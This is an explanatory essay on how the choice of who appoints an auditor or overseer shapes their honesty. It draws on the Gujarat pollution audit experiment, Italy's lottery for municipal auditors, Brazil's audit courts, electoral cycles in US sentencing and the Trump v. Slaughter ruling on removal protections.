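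Plants knew when the auditor was coming, while the colleges turned up unannounced. A plant could run its filters for the audit and switch them off afterwards, so the auditor's reading could be accurate for that day and still be lower than the college's. This may inflate the estimate of false reporting in both groups. It is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, because plants in the reform group also knew the date and had, if anything, more reason to clean up for it.

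The plants responded to the more honest audits by polluting less. Average pollution in the reform group was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in waste water, and air pollution showed no clear change.

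The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. This fits the way the regulator punished violations, since an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty only for plants far above the limit. Plants that exceeded a limit by less than half faced a closure notice or a cut in their power supply in under 10% of cases, while those at more than ten times the limit faced one in over 70%.

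The emissions result is also less secure than the reporting result, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap, because these plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

### When an auditor tells the truth

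In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) studied what happens when a supervisor and the person they supervise can make a private deal. In his main example, a worker makes parts, and an engineer samples them for faults and reports to the owner, who can't see the faults herself. If the owner can observe every payment, she can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer a flat salary, so that he gains nothing by lying, and paying the worker according to the report. If the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two do best by hiding the faults and sharing the worker's higher pay. The reports are then worthless, so the owner may as well not hire an engineer.

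Tirole notes that this is an extreme case. If the owner can observe something else connected with quality, she can tie the engineer's pay to it, and the re-checks in Gujarat made this possible. He also argues that most hidden rewards are not money and that long relationships make such deals easier to keep. A plant in Gujarat did not have to hide its reward, since it could openly hire the same auditor again.

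A much simplified version of the model fits in one line. Let s be the chance of a re-check, F what the auditor loses if caught lying, w the reward for accuracy, and V the future business that the client controls. The auditor tells the truth if

sF + w ≥ V

Suppose V is 30, s is 0.2, F is 60 and there is no reward for accuracy. The auditor can expect to lose 12 by lying and 30 by telling the truth, so he lies. Any one of three changes would make him tell the truth. A lottery could reduce V to zero, the chance of a re-check could rise to 0.5, which would raise his expected loss from lying to 30, or he could get a reward of at least 18 for accuracy. Someone who sees only that the auditor has become honest can't tell which change was responsible.

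The condition omits the cost of taking readings, c, which an auditor also saves by inventing them. He therefore tells the truth only if sF + w is at least V + c. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the readings properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per plant, so c is about 26 in thousands of rupees. In the same units, the bonus scheme paid the most accurate auditors 17.5 more than the least accurate. The other numbers in the table are invented.

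| Arrangement | Cost of lying (sF + w) | Gain from lying (V + c) | Does the auditor tell the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses, 20% re-checked | 12 | 56 | No |
| Lottery, 20% re-checked | 12 | 26 | No |
| Client chooses, 50% re-checked | 30 | 56 | No |
| Lottery, 50% re-checked | 30 | 26 | Yes |
| Lottery, 20% re-checked, accuracy pay | 29.5 | 26 | Yes |

With these numbers, the lottery and more re-checking are enough only when combined. An auditor chosen by lottery has nobody to please, but he still has little reason to do the work. In the actual experiment, auditors reported more honestly from the first year, before they were paid for accuracy. Many probably feared losing more than the 60 assumed here, such as their certificate and all the business that came with it.

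### Which part of the reform worked?

The reform changed every term in the condition except the cost of the work. The lottery and the central pool reduced V, the re-checks raised s, and the bonus raised w. The higher fee may have raised F, because an auditor expelled from the scheme would lose better-paid work. Duflo and colleagues state that they could not separate these effects in their experiment.

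The researchers had practical reasons for testing a package. Testing every combination of the four components would have required 16 groups, with about 30 plants in each. Even testing only the lottery and the re-checks, separately and together, would have required four groups and stretched the sample. If each had accounted for half of the fall in false reports, its effect would have been only about twice its standard error, by a rough calculation from the published figures, and a trial of that size would often have missed it. Some combinations also seemed pointless to them. Without re-checks, for example, an auditor could simply keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the client.

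Because of this choice, the 80% fall cannot be attributed to appointment alone. Pay and checking changed along with the appointer, unlike in the ideal design with four groups. The plants' own auditors worked almost unchecked for low fees, while those assigned by lottery were re-checked and paid nearly twice as much. The two averages would fit almost any split of the effect among appointment, pay and checking. The old system was also so bad that many different reforms might have improved it a great deal.

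The experiment left the auditors' mandate unchanged, with the same form and limits for both groups, but about 29% of reports in one group falsely showed compliance, compared with 5% in the other. A clear written standard was therefore not enough to make auditors comply with the regulator when the plants they audited chose them and almost nobody checked their work. It is unknown whether a better mandate would have helped, though a numerical limit is hard to make clearer.

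#### The same auditors under both systems

Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants in the same year: 9 of 42 firms in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. Such a firm might audit one plant that had hired it and another assigned to it by lottery. Across all firms, readings in the reform group were 15 percentage points less likely to show compliance. When Duflo and colleagues compared readings by the same firm in the two groups, the difference was 18 points.

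The difference did not shrink in the second comparison, as it should have if the reform had worked by bringing in stricter firms, so a selection effect is unlikely to explain the result. The comparison is also evidence against the idea that better-paid auditors did better work simply because they had more resources, since a firm could have spent the extra money at both kinds of plant.

This evidence is limited because it concerns firms, and a firm with several teams could have sent its most careful people to the plants where colleges might re-check them. The estimate is also less certain when Duflo and colleagues compare the auditors' readings with the colleges' from the same plants. The reform reduced under-reporting by 0.21 standard deviations across all firms, but the within-firm estimate is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.10, which is compatible with no effect.

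Who appoints the auditor can matter even if the same firms do the audits. A firm could be more lenient with a plant that hired it because it wants to be rehired, feels obliged to the plant, or knows that nobody will re-check its readings there. All three would produce the same difference within a firm.

#### Accuracy pay and re-checks

The timing of the bonus also gives some evidence of its separate effect, because the lottery, the fixed fee and the re-checks were already in place when it began. During the first year, reported pollution in the reform group gradually fell, probably because the plants were becoming cleaner. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, then began to fall again. It seems more likely that the auditors began under-reporting less than that the plants suddenly became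 dirtier just as the bonus arrived. The jump was about as large as the estimated gap between the two groups at the start of the experiment, 0.22 standard deviations.

However, the bonus was not randomly assigned, and other things changed at the same time. To explain the new pay formula, the researchers showed each auditor how its first-year readings would have scored, which also made it clear that the re-checks were being used. The number of audit firms in the reform group also rose from 18 to 27. Either change could account for part of the jump.

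The evidence that re-checks work on their own is weaker, and Duflo and colleagues call it tentative. When the colleges finally visited plants in the comparison group, audit firms that had recently had a client re-checked began to report more accurately at other plants in that group. Those plants still chose and paid their auditors, so V had not changed, but the auditors had presumably realised that s was no longer zero. In the reform group, where re-checks were routine, a recent re-check made no difference.

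The Gujarat experiment provides some separate evidence for accuracy pay and for re-checks, but none that randomly assigning auditors makes them honest by itself. The argument for random assignment is persuasive but theoretical. As long as a plant can hire a different auditor next year, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency.

### What Gujarat kept

The regulator's leadership approved the three main changes in 2012: the lottery, the fixed fee and the re-checks. Because the audit scheme came from a court order, the High Court also had to approve them, and the new rules took effect only in January 2015. Since March of that year, software has assigned auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can decide who audits a particular plant. Plants pay a fixed fee for the audit.

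The regulator didn't keep the re-checks when the experiment became policy. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that had helped fund the experiment, officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves in 2019 and nobody was going back to the plants to repeat the readings. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the practicable suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects the reason was a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of the existing auditors.

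In terms of the model, Gujarat reduced V but left s close to zero. The experiment did not test this combination, so its 80% reduction can't be used to judge how honest the audits have been since 2015. They may well be better than before, because the fixed fee pays for real measurements and clients can no longer choose a lenient auditor. But an auditor who invents the readings now keeps more money than he used to, with little risk that anyone will notice.

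Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on versions of the scheme but changed nothing. In 2019 plants there were still certifying their own compliance in an annual statement. Neither state had third-party auditors to reassign or a court order requiring them, and 3ie thinks Gujarat's history with both was an important reason reform was possible there.

The same researchers have since tried other ways of getting reliable information about pollution. In Surat, instruments inside the chimneys send live readings to the regulator, so plants have no auditor to choose. A randomly chosen half of 344 plants that already had these instruments joined a market in emission permits and cut their emissions by 20 to 30% relative to the rest. Because both groups had the instruments, the reduction is an effect of the market, not of replacing auditors with machines. In the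 neighbouring state of Maharashtra, the regulator rates large plants from one to five stars, based on the government's own tests, and publishes the ratings. Early results reported by J-PAL suggest that plants with a public rating are more likely to receive a notice that could lead to legal action, so publicity may put some pressure on the regulator as well as on the plants.

In August 2025 India's government issued national Environment Audit Rules, which adopt the lottery. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), a summary for civil service candidates, lists random assignment of registered auditors among the main features. A designated agency certifies the auditors and monitors their performance, and a summary by TaxTMI, a legal information service, mentions bans on conflicts of interest and penalties including suspension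 and debarment. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article on the legal blog Law and Other Things, objects that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. The penalties raise F, but they will deter false reports only if someone regularly returns to the plants to repeat the measurements.

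## Public auditors in Italy and Brazil

Italian mayors used to choose the accountants who audited their towns' budgets. A law of August 2011 replaced this with a lottery but didn't change the auditors' tasks or pay. Italy therefore isolates the effect of appointment better than Gujarat, where the fee and the re-checks changed too. Brazil allows a different test because its state audit courts assign cases by lot among political appointees and career officials.

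### From the mayor's choice to a lottery

Italy has about 8,000 municipalities, from villages to Rome. They can't default on their debts, and their deficits count towards the national deficit, so the national government sets rules for their budgets and relies on local auditors to help enforce them. The national government is the principal, and the mayor's administration is the overseen party. The town council formally appointed the auditor, but the mayor always has a majority on the council, so in practice the mayor was also the appointer.

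Most of these auditors are self-employed accountants who also work for private clients. Towns with fewer than 15,000 people have one auditor, and larger ones have a board of three. The auditors' own association counts more than 200 mandated tasks a year, including opinions on new borrowing and checks on tax forecasts. After the council approves the accounts, the auditor reports to the national Court of Auditors, which can start proceedings against a town that breaks the rules.

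A council could dismiss an auditor only by proving a breach of duty. But auditors served three-year terms that the council could renew once, and councils did so 57% of the time. Nearly a third of auditors lived in the town they audited, and 7% shared a surname with a local politician.

The government introduced the lottery during the European debt crisis, when it was under pressure to control public debt. Local offices of the interior ministry now use a computer to draw three names for each post from a public list of accountants. The town must take the first unless that person declines or is ineligible. About a fifth of those drawn first decline, and distance from home best predicts who does. For towns with 5,000 people or more, the offices can draw only accountants who have audited a municipality before.

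After the change, only 1% of auditors served a second term in the same town, and only 1% lived there. The average journey from an auditor's home to the town rose from 17 minutes to 62. About 60% of the accountants on the new list had never audited a town, which suggests the old system had kept many qualified people out.

### What happened to the towns' finances

Each town joined the lottery when its current auditor's term ran out, between December 2012 and 2015. The dates depended on appointment cycles that had begun years earlier, and mayors could not change them. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, used this staggered start for a difference-in-differences study, which compares changes in places that a reform has reached with changes over the same period in places that it has not. Suppose budgets improve by €30 a head in towns that have joined the lottery and by €14 in towns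 still waiting. The €14 presumably reflects things that affected every town, such as a new national tax, so the method attributes the other €16 to the lottery.

This is right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that directly, but Vannutelli found no sign that their finances were diverging beforehand. The towns that joined first were larger on average, so she allowed each size class to follow its own trend. Her comparison group included only towns still waiting for the lottery, because towns that had recently joined might still be changing. Her data cover 5,603 towns from 2007 to 2015.

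Her main measure is the net surplus, a town's revenue minus its spending, leaving out transfers from higher levels of government and interest on existing debt. By this measure the average town had a deficit of about €195 a head. The lottery improved the balance by €16 a head, or 8%. The improvement appeared in the new auditor's first year and lasted the full three-year term. Towns also spent about 9% more on repaying debt.

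The towns did this by collecting more property tax, not by cutting services. Revenue from the tax on buildings other than owner-occupied homes rose by more than 20%, while the tax rate stayed the same. The increase was larger in towns where the tax authorities had earlier found many undeclared buildings. Mayors had probably tolerated some evasion to keep the evaders' votes, which became harder when an auditor insisted on a balanced budget.

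Debt repayments rose, but new borrowing rose too, by over 22%. Vannutelli thinks towns used some of it to replace old loans with cheaper ones. For the average town, this means roughly €28 per person of extra borrowing and €6 of extra repayment, so total debt may not have fallen. The borrowing estimate may be somewhat too high, however, because the early towns' borrowing had already followed a different path some years before the lottery.

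The estimated effect on the surplus also varies with the method. It falls to €9 if each region is allowed its own trend, and to about €7 with another standard estimator. But the comparison may understate the effect, because towns still waiting for the lottery improved by about €10 a head if a neighbouring town had already joined, perhaps because their mayors anticipated the change. When Vannutelli leaves such neighbours out of the comparison group, her estimate rises to €29.

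All of this evidence is about what towns did. Nobody re-examined the auditors' work the way engineering colleges re-checked readings in Gujarat. The claim that the new auditors complied better with the national government is therefore an inference from budgets. It is a fairly strong inference because the auditors' written mandate did not change.

### Selection, matching and incentives

The lottery changed who worked as an auditor (selection), which auditor went to which town (allocation, or matching), and what an auditor could gain by pleasing a mayor (incentives). To examine each change, Vannutelli compared the lottery's effect in two groups of towns.

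| Channel | Groups compared | Gain in net surplus per head | Rise in debt repayments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Drew an experienced municipal auditor / a newcomer | €2 / €24 | 0% / 4% |
| Matching | Auditor lives less than an hour away / at least an hour away | €5 / €28 | 4% / 10% |
| Incentives | Last auditor before the lottery in second term / first term | €8 / €10 | 6% / 13% |

The selection test uses towns with fewer than 5,000 people, which were randomly assigned either a newcomer or someone who had audited towns before. Nearly all of the improvement came from the newcomers. The auditors whom mayors used to hire were apparently less effective even when no mayor had picked them. They may have been lenient by temperament or become lenient over years of working for mayors, but the comparison can't distinguish these explanations.

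Selection of this kind can't fully explain the gains, because larger towns, which could draw only experienced auditors, improved too. Their surplus rose by about €14 per person and their debt repayments by roughly a fifth. In these towns the lottery mostly reshuffled people who were already working as auditors, so the gains must have come largely from new matches between auditors and towns or from new incentives.

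Vannutelli compared towns where the lottery assigned a nearby auditor with towns where it assigned a distant one. Almost all of the improvement in the surplus came in towns whose auditor lived at least an hour's drive away. Mayors had chosen neither kind of auditor, so gratitude for the appointment can't explain the gap. An auditor who lives nearby may know the people involved, or may want the town to keep spending on things she uses herself. A lottery among local accountants would probably have achieved much less. However, the gap may be partly due to accountants being more likely to turn down distant towns, since those who accepted may have been unusually committed.

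The test of incentives compares towns by whether their last auditor under the old system was in a first or second term. Only first-term auditors could hope for reappointment, so if that hope made auditors lenient, the lottery should have had a larger effect in their towns. Debt repayments did rise more in those towns, by 13% compared with 6% in the others, but there was no clear difference in the surplus. This comparison probably understates the retention incentive, because second-term auditors had already been kept on by a mayor who liked them and could still hope for work from other mayors.

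A mayor's choice of auditor seems to matter even apart from the prospect of reappointment. Mayors serve for five years and auditors for three, so a new mayor often inherited her predecessor's auditor. Before the lottery, surpluses were about €7 per person lower in years when the sitting mayor had appointed the auditor. Many inherited auditors also needed her support for a second term, so they had a similar reason to please her. The difference may therefore reflect whom she chose, or that person's loyalty, rather than the prospect of reappointment.

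These comparisons show that a fixed single term would probably have achieved only part of the lottery's effect. They do not establish each channel's share of the total effect, because they use different groups of towns and the channels overlap, since a newcomer can also live far away.

### A second study with the opposite result

Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020) studied the same reform in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*. They found that towns' reported surpluses fell by €34 to €42 per person and that towns failed slightly more of the official criteria for financial distress. They believe the towns' finances were already bad and the new auditors stopped mayors from hiding it.

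Their supporting evidence comes from Benford's law, which says that in many naturally occurring sets of figures, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. People who invent numbers tend to miss this pattern. After the lottery began, town accounts in central and southern Italy moved closer to the pattern, though accounts in the country as a whole did not. Reappointment had been more common in the centre and south (65%) than in the north (46%), so auditors in the centre and south may have had more reason to overlook invented figures.

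One study therefore finds that reported finances improved and the other that they worsened, yet both conclude that the lottery made auditors more independent. If either result can count as success, the budget figures are a weak test of the theory. Knowing which result is right would be useful.

Most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of comparison group. Five Italian regions with special autonomy stayed outside the 2011 law. Vannutelli excludes them because they set their own budget rules, while Barone and colleagues include them as places the reform never reached. Barone and colleagues also break down their result by comparison group. When they compare lottery towns with towns that never joined, surpluses fall by €49 to €86 a head, depending on how long the new auditor had been in place. When they compare towns that joined at different dates, the result ranges from a fall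 of €12 to a rise of €13.

Vannutelli reran their analysis with the autonomous regions included and also found a fall, of €24 to €34. She concludes that these regions most likely account for the difference. This is plausible, because the law that created the lottery also cut transfers and tightened budget rules, so budgets in the ordinary regions may have diverged from those in the autonomous ones for reasons unrelated to auditors.

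Two other features of the study by Barone and colleagues weaken the negative result. Their data include surpluses as high as €51,000 a head, and when they drop the most extreme 2% of values, the fall shrinks to between €9 and €15. They describe public finances as worsening in towns with more than 15,000 people too. The distress criteria did worsen there, but their estimates show surpluses rising by €23 to €36.

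Vannutelli's reported improvement is therefore more credible, but Barone and colleagues may still be right that the accounts became more honest. Their Benford result doesn't settle this, since central and southern Italy presumably includes Sicily and Sardinia, both special regions. Better evidence comes from Vannutelli's data on debts that towns had run up outside their approved budgets and later acknowledged. After the lottery, these acknowledged debts rose by about a quarter in towns where the police had investigated corruption, but did not clearly change elsewhere. If the new auditors also ended some flattering bookkeeping, town finances improved more than reported.

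### Brazil's audit courts

Each Brazilian state has an audit court that reviews the state's public accounts and, in most states, those of its municipalities. Despite the name, these courts are not part of the judiciary. Their rulings matter to politicians because a mayor whose accounts are rejected can be barred from standing for office again.

A state audit court has seven councillors. The state assembly chooses four and the governor chooses three. The governor can choose only one of the three freely. Another must be one of the court's career auditors and the third must be one of the prosecutors attached to the court, usually from a shortlist of three names. The career auditors enter through a competitive examination. They also stand in for councillors and handle cases themselves.

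In *Can Politicians Police Themselves?* (*Comparative Political Studies*, 2016), Hidalgo, Canello and Lima-de-Oliveira used the courts' assignment of cases by lottery as a natural experiment. Because of the lottery, political appointees and career auditors receive a similar mix of honest and dishonest politicians, and they apply the same law to them. Without it, an appointee who rarely punished anyone might have had easier cases.

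They found that councillors whom politicians could choose freely were less likely than career auditors to punish lawbreaking politicians. The gap was largest when the politician belonged to the councillor's own party. Councillors whom the governor had to choose from professional staff still favoured politicians, so the professional requirements did not remove the bias.

A lower rate of punishment could mean that the career auditors are too harsh, so the pattern across parties is stronger evidence of bias. A councillor who is merely cautious should be equally cautious with every party, and the law does not mention parties.

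Brazil also narrows down the possible explanations. Councillors keep their posts until compulsory retirement, so they don't depend on anyone for reappointment. Cases are assigned by lottery, so politicians can't steer one to a friendly councillor. Two main explanations remain. Politicians may choose people who sympathise with politicians, including some former politicians, or councillors may feel indebted to those who gave them a secure and well-paid post.

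The remaining bias among the professionally qualified appointees is not very surprising, because even a short list leaves the appointer a good deal of influence. Suppose career staff differ in how severe a violation must be before they flag it, with thresholds spread evenly from 40 to 80. A random draw gives an average threshold of 60. If the governor sees three random names and picks the most lenient, the average is 70, halfway to the 80 he would get by choosing freely from the whole staff. When the Italian region of Friuli Venezia Giulia later adopted a version of the lottery, it let towns choose among the candidates drawn. On these invented numbers, that would give mayors back half the influence a strict lottery takes away.

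### The price of a lottery

The person who appoints an auditor may know who is good at the job. A mayor who has worked with the local accountants knows which of them read the contracts before signing, and choosing auditors by lottery makes no use of this knowledge.

Suppose, as before, that auditors should flag every violation above a severity of 50, and that nobody can check their work. An honest mayor picks an auditor with a threshold of 55 who notices 90% of violations, and so flags 81% of those he should. A mayor with something to hide picks an equally capable auditor with a threshold of 80, who flags 36%. The lottery assigns an average accountant with a threshold of 65 who notices 70% of violations, and he flags 49% of those he should. If all towns have equally many violations, letting mayors choose catches more overall than the lottery does as long as at least 29% of mayors are honest.

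Egorov and Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) gives a reason to doubt that the second mayor would pick someone capable. In their model, a ruler chooses a minister, and a rival may later invite that minister to join a plot. The minister wants to betray the ruler only if the plot will succeed, and a more competent minister is better at judging whether it will.

Suppose the ruler is weak enough to fall 30% of the time, and a minister gains 10 from joining a successful plot and loses 5 from joining a failed one. A minister who can't tell whether the ruler is weak expects 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5, or −0.5, from treason, so he stays loyal. A minister capable enough to tell waits until the ruler is weak and then joins the plot. Harsher punishments and promised rewards don't deter him, because a fallen ruler can't deliver either. The ruler therefore has to weigh a capable minister's value against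 the danger he poses, which leads vulnerable rulers to prefer mediocre ministers and lets secure rulers choose competent ones.

A mayor with hidden debts has a reason to avoid an auditor who is good at finding them. Her reason is similar to a dictator's, although an auditor who reports a hidden debt is doing his duty. If she picks an auditor who notices only half of the violations, he flags 20% of them in the example instead of 36%. Mayors' choices would then do better than the lottery only if nearly half of all mayors were honest.

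The Italian results don't suggest that the lottery did much harm in well-run towns. In towns where the surplus had been above the median in 2011, it still rose by about €11 a head, compared with €23 in the others. If the mayors of the healthier towns had been choosing the best accountants, their towns' finances should have suffered when the lottery took away that choice. They might have suffered over a longer period, but the data end in 2015.

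Competence does seem to matter, however. In a later revision of her paper, Vannutelli reports that the lottery's effects were larger with more expert auditors, and she suggests that there may be a trade-off between bias and information. This can be consistent with the earlier finding that newcomers did best in small towns, because the newcomers were new only to municipal auditing. Auditors under the lottery had spent as long in the accounting profession as those before it, about 17 years on average. An auditor's effectiveness may therefore depend on professional skill rather than years of service to mayors.

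*Auditor Expertise* (Schelker, 2009) found that US states requiring their auditor to hold a professional degree had lower debt, lower spending and better credit ratings. These states may also be more careful with money in other ways, so the requirement itself may not be the cause.

A lottery can preserve some competence by restricting who may enter, as Italy does for its larger towns. This works for qualifications that can be written into a rule, such as years in the profession, but it makes no use of whatever else an appointer knows about the candidates. In December 2019 Italy's large municipalities regained the right to choose the heads of their audit boards. Their accounts are the most complicated, so they have the strongest case for choosing an expert, but a mayor who wanted to appoint a friend could have made the same argument.

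## The threat of removal: elected judges and US watchdogs

Italy's lottery for municipal auditors changed who did the work and, at the same time, took away the hope of a second term. Researchers can study the threat of removal alone by following an overseer who stays in the post as the decision on whether to keep her approaches. Her character and training hardly change over a few years, so selection can't explain a change in her decisions. Gratitude can't easily explain it either, since there is no reason for it to grow as the date approaches.

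In 39 American states, trial judges must stand for election periodically to stay on the bench. A judge who sentences criminals oversees them on behalf of the public. Her mandate is the criminal law, often with guidelines that give a normal range of sentences for each offence. Voters can remove her, but few know what she does on an ordinary day.

### When a threat is worth obeying

Suppose an overseer can please whoever decides on her job, at a cost c to herself. Let B be the value of keeping the post, and p the amount by which complying raises her chance of keeping it. The decision lies in the future, so she discounts it by a factor δ, which is less than 1. She complies if

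δpB ≥ c

With B at 10, p at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, she accepts costs of up to 4.5. In her last term she has no post to keep, so she accepts none. This adds a delay to the condition for effort from Landa and Le Bihan's model.

If δ is the discount for one year, the overseer accepts costs of up to only 3.3 when the decision is four years away, and 1.7 when it is ten years away. An overseer with a fixed term should therefore comply more as the term runs out and less once she has secured another term.

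The number p is how much complying raises an overseer's chance of keeping her post. If she would have a 60% chance by complying and a 10% chance by refusing, p is 0.5. If she is certain to keep the post whatever she does, or certain to lose it, p is zero and she has no reason to obey.

The cost c includes only what the overseer herself bears. A judge who adds six months to a stranger's sentence may feel bad about it, but the stranger serves the time. Even a small risk to her job could therefore change her decision.

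### Harsher sentences before elections

Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, argued that elections push judges towards harsher sentences. Most voters know little about a judge's record, so a single publicised case can decide what they think of her. They are also more likely to notice a sentence that was too short. If a man commits a robbery after an early release, reporters may ask who let him out, whereas few people hear about a prisoner who serves two years too many. Huber and Gordon therefore predicted that judges who want to keep their jobs would become harsher as the vote approaches.

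They tested this on 22,095 criminal cases from Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Judges there serve ten-year terms, after which voters decide in a yes-or-no vote whether each one stays. Different judges face this vote in different years, which helps rule out other explanations. If the public had become angrier about crime in a particular year, judges far from a vote would have felt that pressure too.

Sentences became longer as the vote came closer. Huber and Gordon attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, or 30 to 45 days per case in the data. Pennsylvania's judges rarely lose these votes, so the threat seems to work even when removal is unlikely.

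Berdejó and Yuchtman (2013), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, found a similar cycle in Washington State, where judges serve four-year terms. Sentences for serious crimes were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's term than at the beginning.

Much of the increase came from sentences above the normal range in the state's guidelines, which judges may impose if they give reasons. Such sentences became 50% more common over the cycle. The judges were still acting within the law, but they used its exceptions more when their jobs were at stake. Fear of removal moved them away from the mandate's standard for ordinary cases and toward what they thought voters wanted.

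All of Washington's judges face election in the same year, so anything else that follows a four-year cycle could produce the same pattern. Judges about to retire provide a check because they serve through the same campaign season but aren't seeking re-election. Berdejó and Yuchtman did not find the pattern among these judges, or for less serious crimes, which seldom make the news. Retiring judges are few and older than their colleagues, which weakens the check, but the result is what the retention condition predicts for a last term.

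The behavior of judges who run unopposed is harder to interpret. A judge may have no opponent because her harsh record deterred challengers, in which case the threat of removal influenced her even without a contest. Gordon and Huber (2007) avoided this problem in *The Effect of Electoral Competitiveness on Incumbent Behavior* by studying Kansas, where 14 judicial districts hold partisan elections for judges and the other 17 hold only a yes-or-no vote, in which the law rules out a challenger.

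Judges in the partisan districts passed harsher sentences. Further tests suggested that this came from the incentive created by possible competition, rather than from voters there electing harsher people. The comparison measures the added effect of a possible opponent, not the full effect of the threat of removal, because voters in the other 17 districts can also dismiss a judge.

Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common Are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, collected data from more than twice as many states as earlier studies and found electoral cycles in sentencing to be much less widespread than those studies had suggested. The cycles appeared mainly where judges faced more competition. This fits the retention condition, since p is close to zero if nobody challenges a judge. The 10% from Washington therefore can't be assumed to hold for elected judges in general.

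We cannot tell from these studies what the right sentence was. Perhaps judges are too lenient early in their terms and an election corrects them. Even so, it is hard to defend a system in which two people who commit the same crime get different sentences because of the date of an election.

### Choosing good people or punishing bad work

The retention condition takes p as given, but p depends on what voters do with the information they get. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, distinguishes two ways voters can use an election. They can punish, by setting a standard and removing anyone who falls short, or select, by keeping whoever seems likely to do the best job from now on.

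If all candidates were identical, voters would lose nothing by replacing the incumbent, so they could carry out any threat to do so. If candidates differ even slightly, voters who look ahead will keep the better one, whatever they threatened before. Incumbents can anticipate this, so a threat that voters would regret carrying out isn't credible. Voters therefore use elections to choose the better candidate rather than to punish past conduct.

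An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose a good overseer has a visible failure in 30% of terms and a bad one in 60%. Voters think the incumbent is good with a probability of 80% and give an unknown replacement 50%. After a failure, they lower their estimate of the incumbent to

(0.8 × 0.3)/(0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 67%

She still looks better than a replacement, so voters keep her. Since they would also keep her after a success, p is zero and she has no reason to give up anything to avoid failing. If their estimate had started at 60%, one failure would have lowered it to 43%, and they would have replaced her. An excellent reputation can therefore remove the threat that was meant to keep an overseer careful.

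Fearon thinks voters mostly use elections to choose good people for office. Voters tend to admire politicians who stick to their principles and distrust those who will do anything to win, which would be strange if elections were meant to make politicians chase votes. Choosing good people may also serve voters well when they can't observe much of what an official does, because a good person behaves well even when nobody is watching.

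The same distinction applies to a president who can dismiss officials. American laws on independent agencies have often allowed removal only "for cause", typically for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Such a law lets the president dismiss an official for bad work, but not merely because he would prefer someone else.

### Dismissals and an order from the White House

In January 2025, at the start of his second term, Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including some he had appointed in his first term. Inspectors general look for waste and fraud inside federal departments and report to Congress as well as to the department's head.

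The law allowed the president to remove inspectors general if he first gave Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, but he had given neither. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors who had sued, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. A notice rule makes removal slower and more embarrassing, but it probably does little to reduce p if the president is willing to wait.

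In February 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14215, which placed many independent agencies under review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. Independent agencies regulate matters such as competition, labour relations and nuclear power. The office, which is part of the White House, had reviewed the major rules of ordinary executive agencies for decades. The order exempted monetary policy. It gave the agencies an instruction and also increased the share of their work that someone would check on the president's behalf.

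An instruction has little effect if the person who receives it can safely ignore it. Commissioners at these agencies had fixed terms and were protected from dismissal without cause. In March Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Two Republicans remained. He accused neither Democrat of neglect or misconduct, and told them that their continued service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities.

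In Fearon's terms, this was selection. It gave commissioners from the other party no particular reason to comply, because nothing suggests that obeying more would have saved them. The threat matters more to those who remain and might one day disagree with the president. Suppose that defying him used to raise a commissioner's risk of dismissal by 5 percentage points and now raises it by 60. With B and δ as before, the highest cost she would accept to avoid defying him rises from 0.45 to 5.4.

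The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, reports that Trump dismissed dozens of officials from independent commissions despite such protections. Members of at least eight agencies sued. The two cases that the Supreme Court fully decided had different outcomes.

### Trump v. Slaughter

On 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect the Federal Trade Commission's members from removal at will. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed this protection.

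Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, who can't carry out the laws alone. The officers who help him are using his power, so he must be able to dismiss them. Otherwise, voters could no longer hold him responsible for what they do. Roberts relied heavily on the first Congress, which debated the removal of department heads in 1789. James Madison described a chain in which the lowest officers depend on the president and the president depends on the community.

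The 1935 decision had rested on the idea that the commission exercised no executive power. Roberts answered that it writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies in court, all of which the Court now regards as executive. He also denied that protected commissioners are free of politics, arguing that Congress will gain influence over them if the president loses control. That is a fair objection to calling them "independent", since commissioners who don't fear the president still need a budget from Congress.

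Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, pointed out that the Constitution contains no general rule on removing officers. Congress and successive presidents had created commissions with this protection since 1887, and for 90 years Congress had relied on the Court's approval when it gave them power. She argued that the elected branches should decide how to balance accountability to the president against expertise and impartiality.

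She also argued that other safeguards depend on this one. The law allows no more than three of the five commissioners to come from one party, but a president can defeat that rule by firing everyone from the other party. Fixed seven-year terms also give commissioners little protection if he can fire them at any time.

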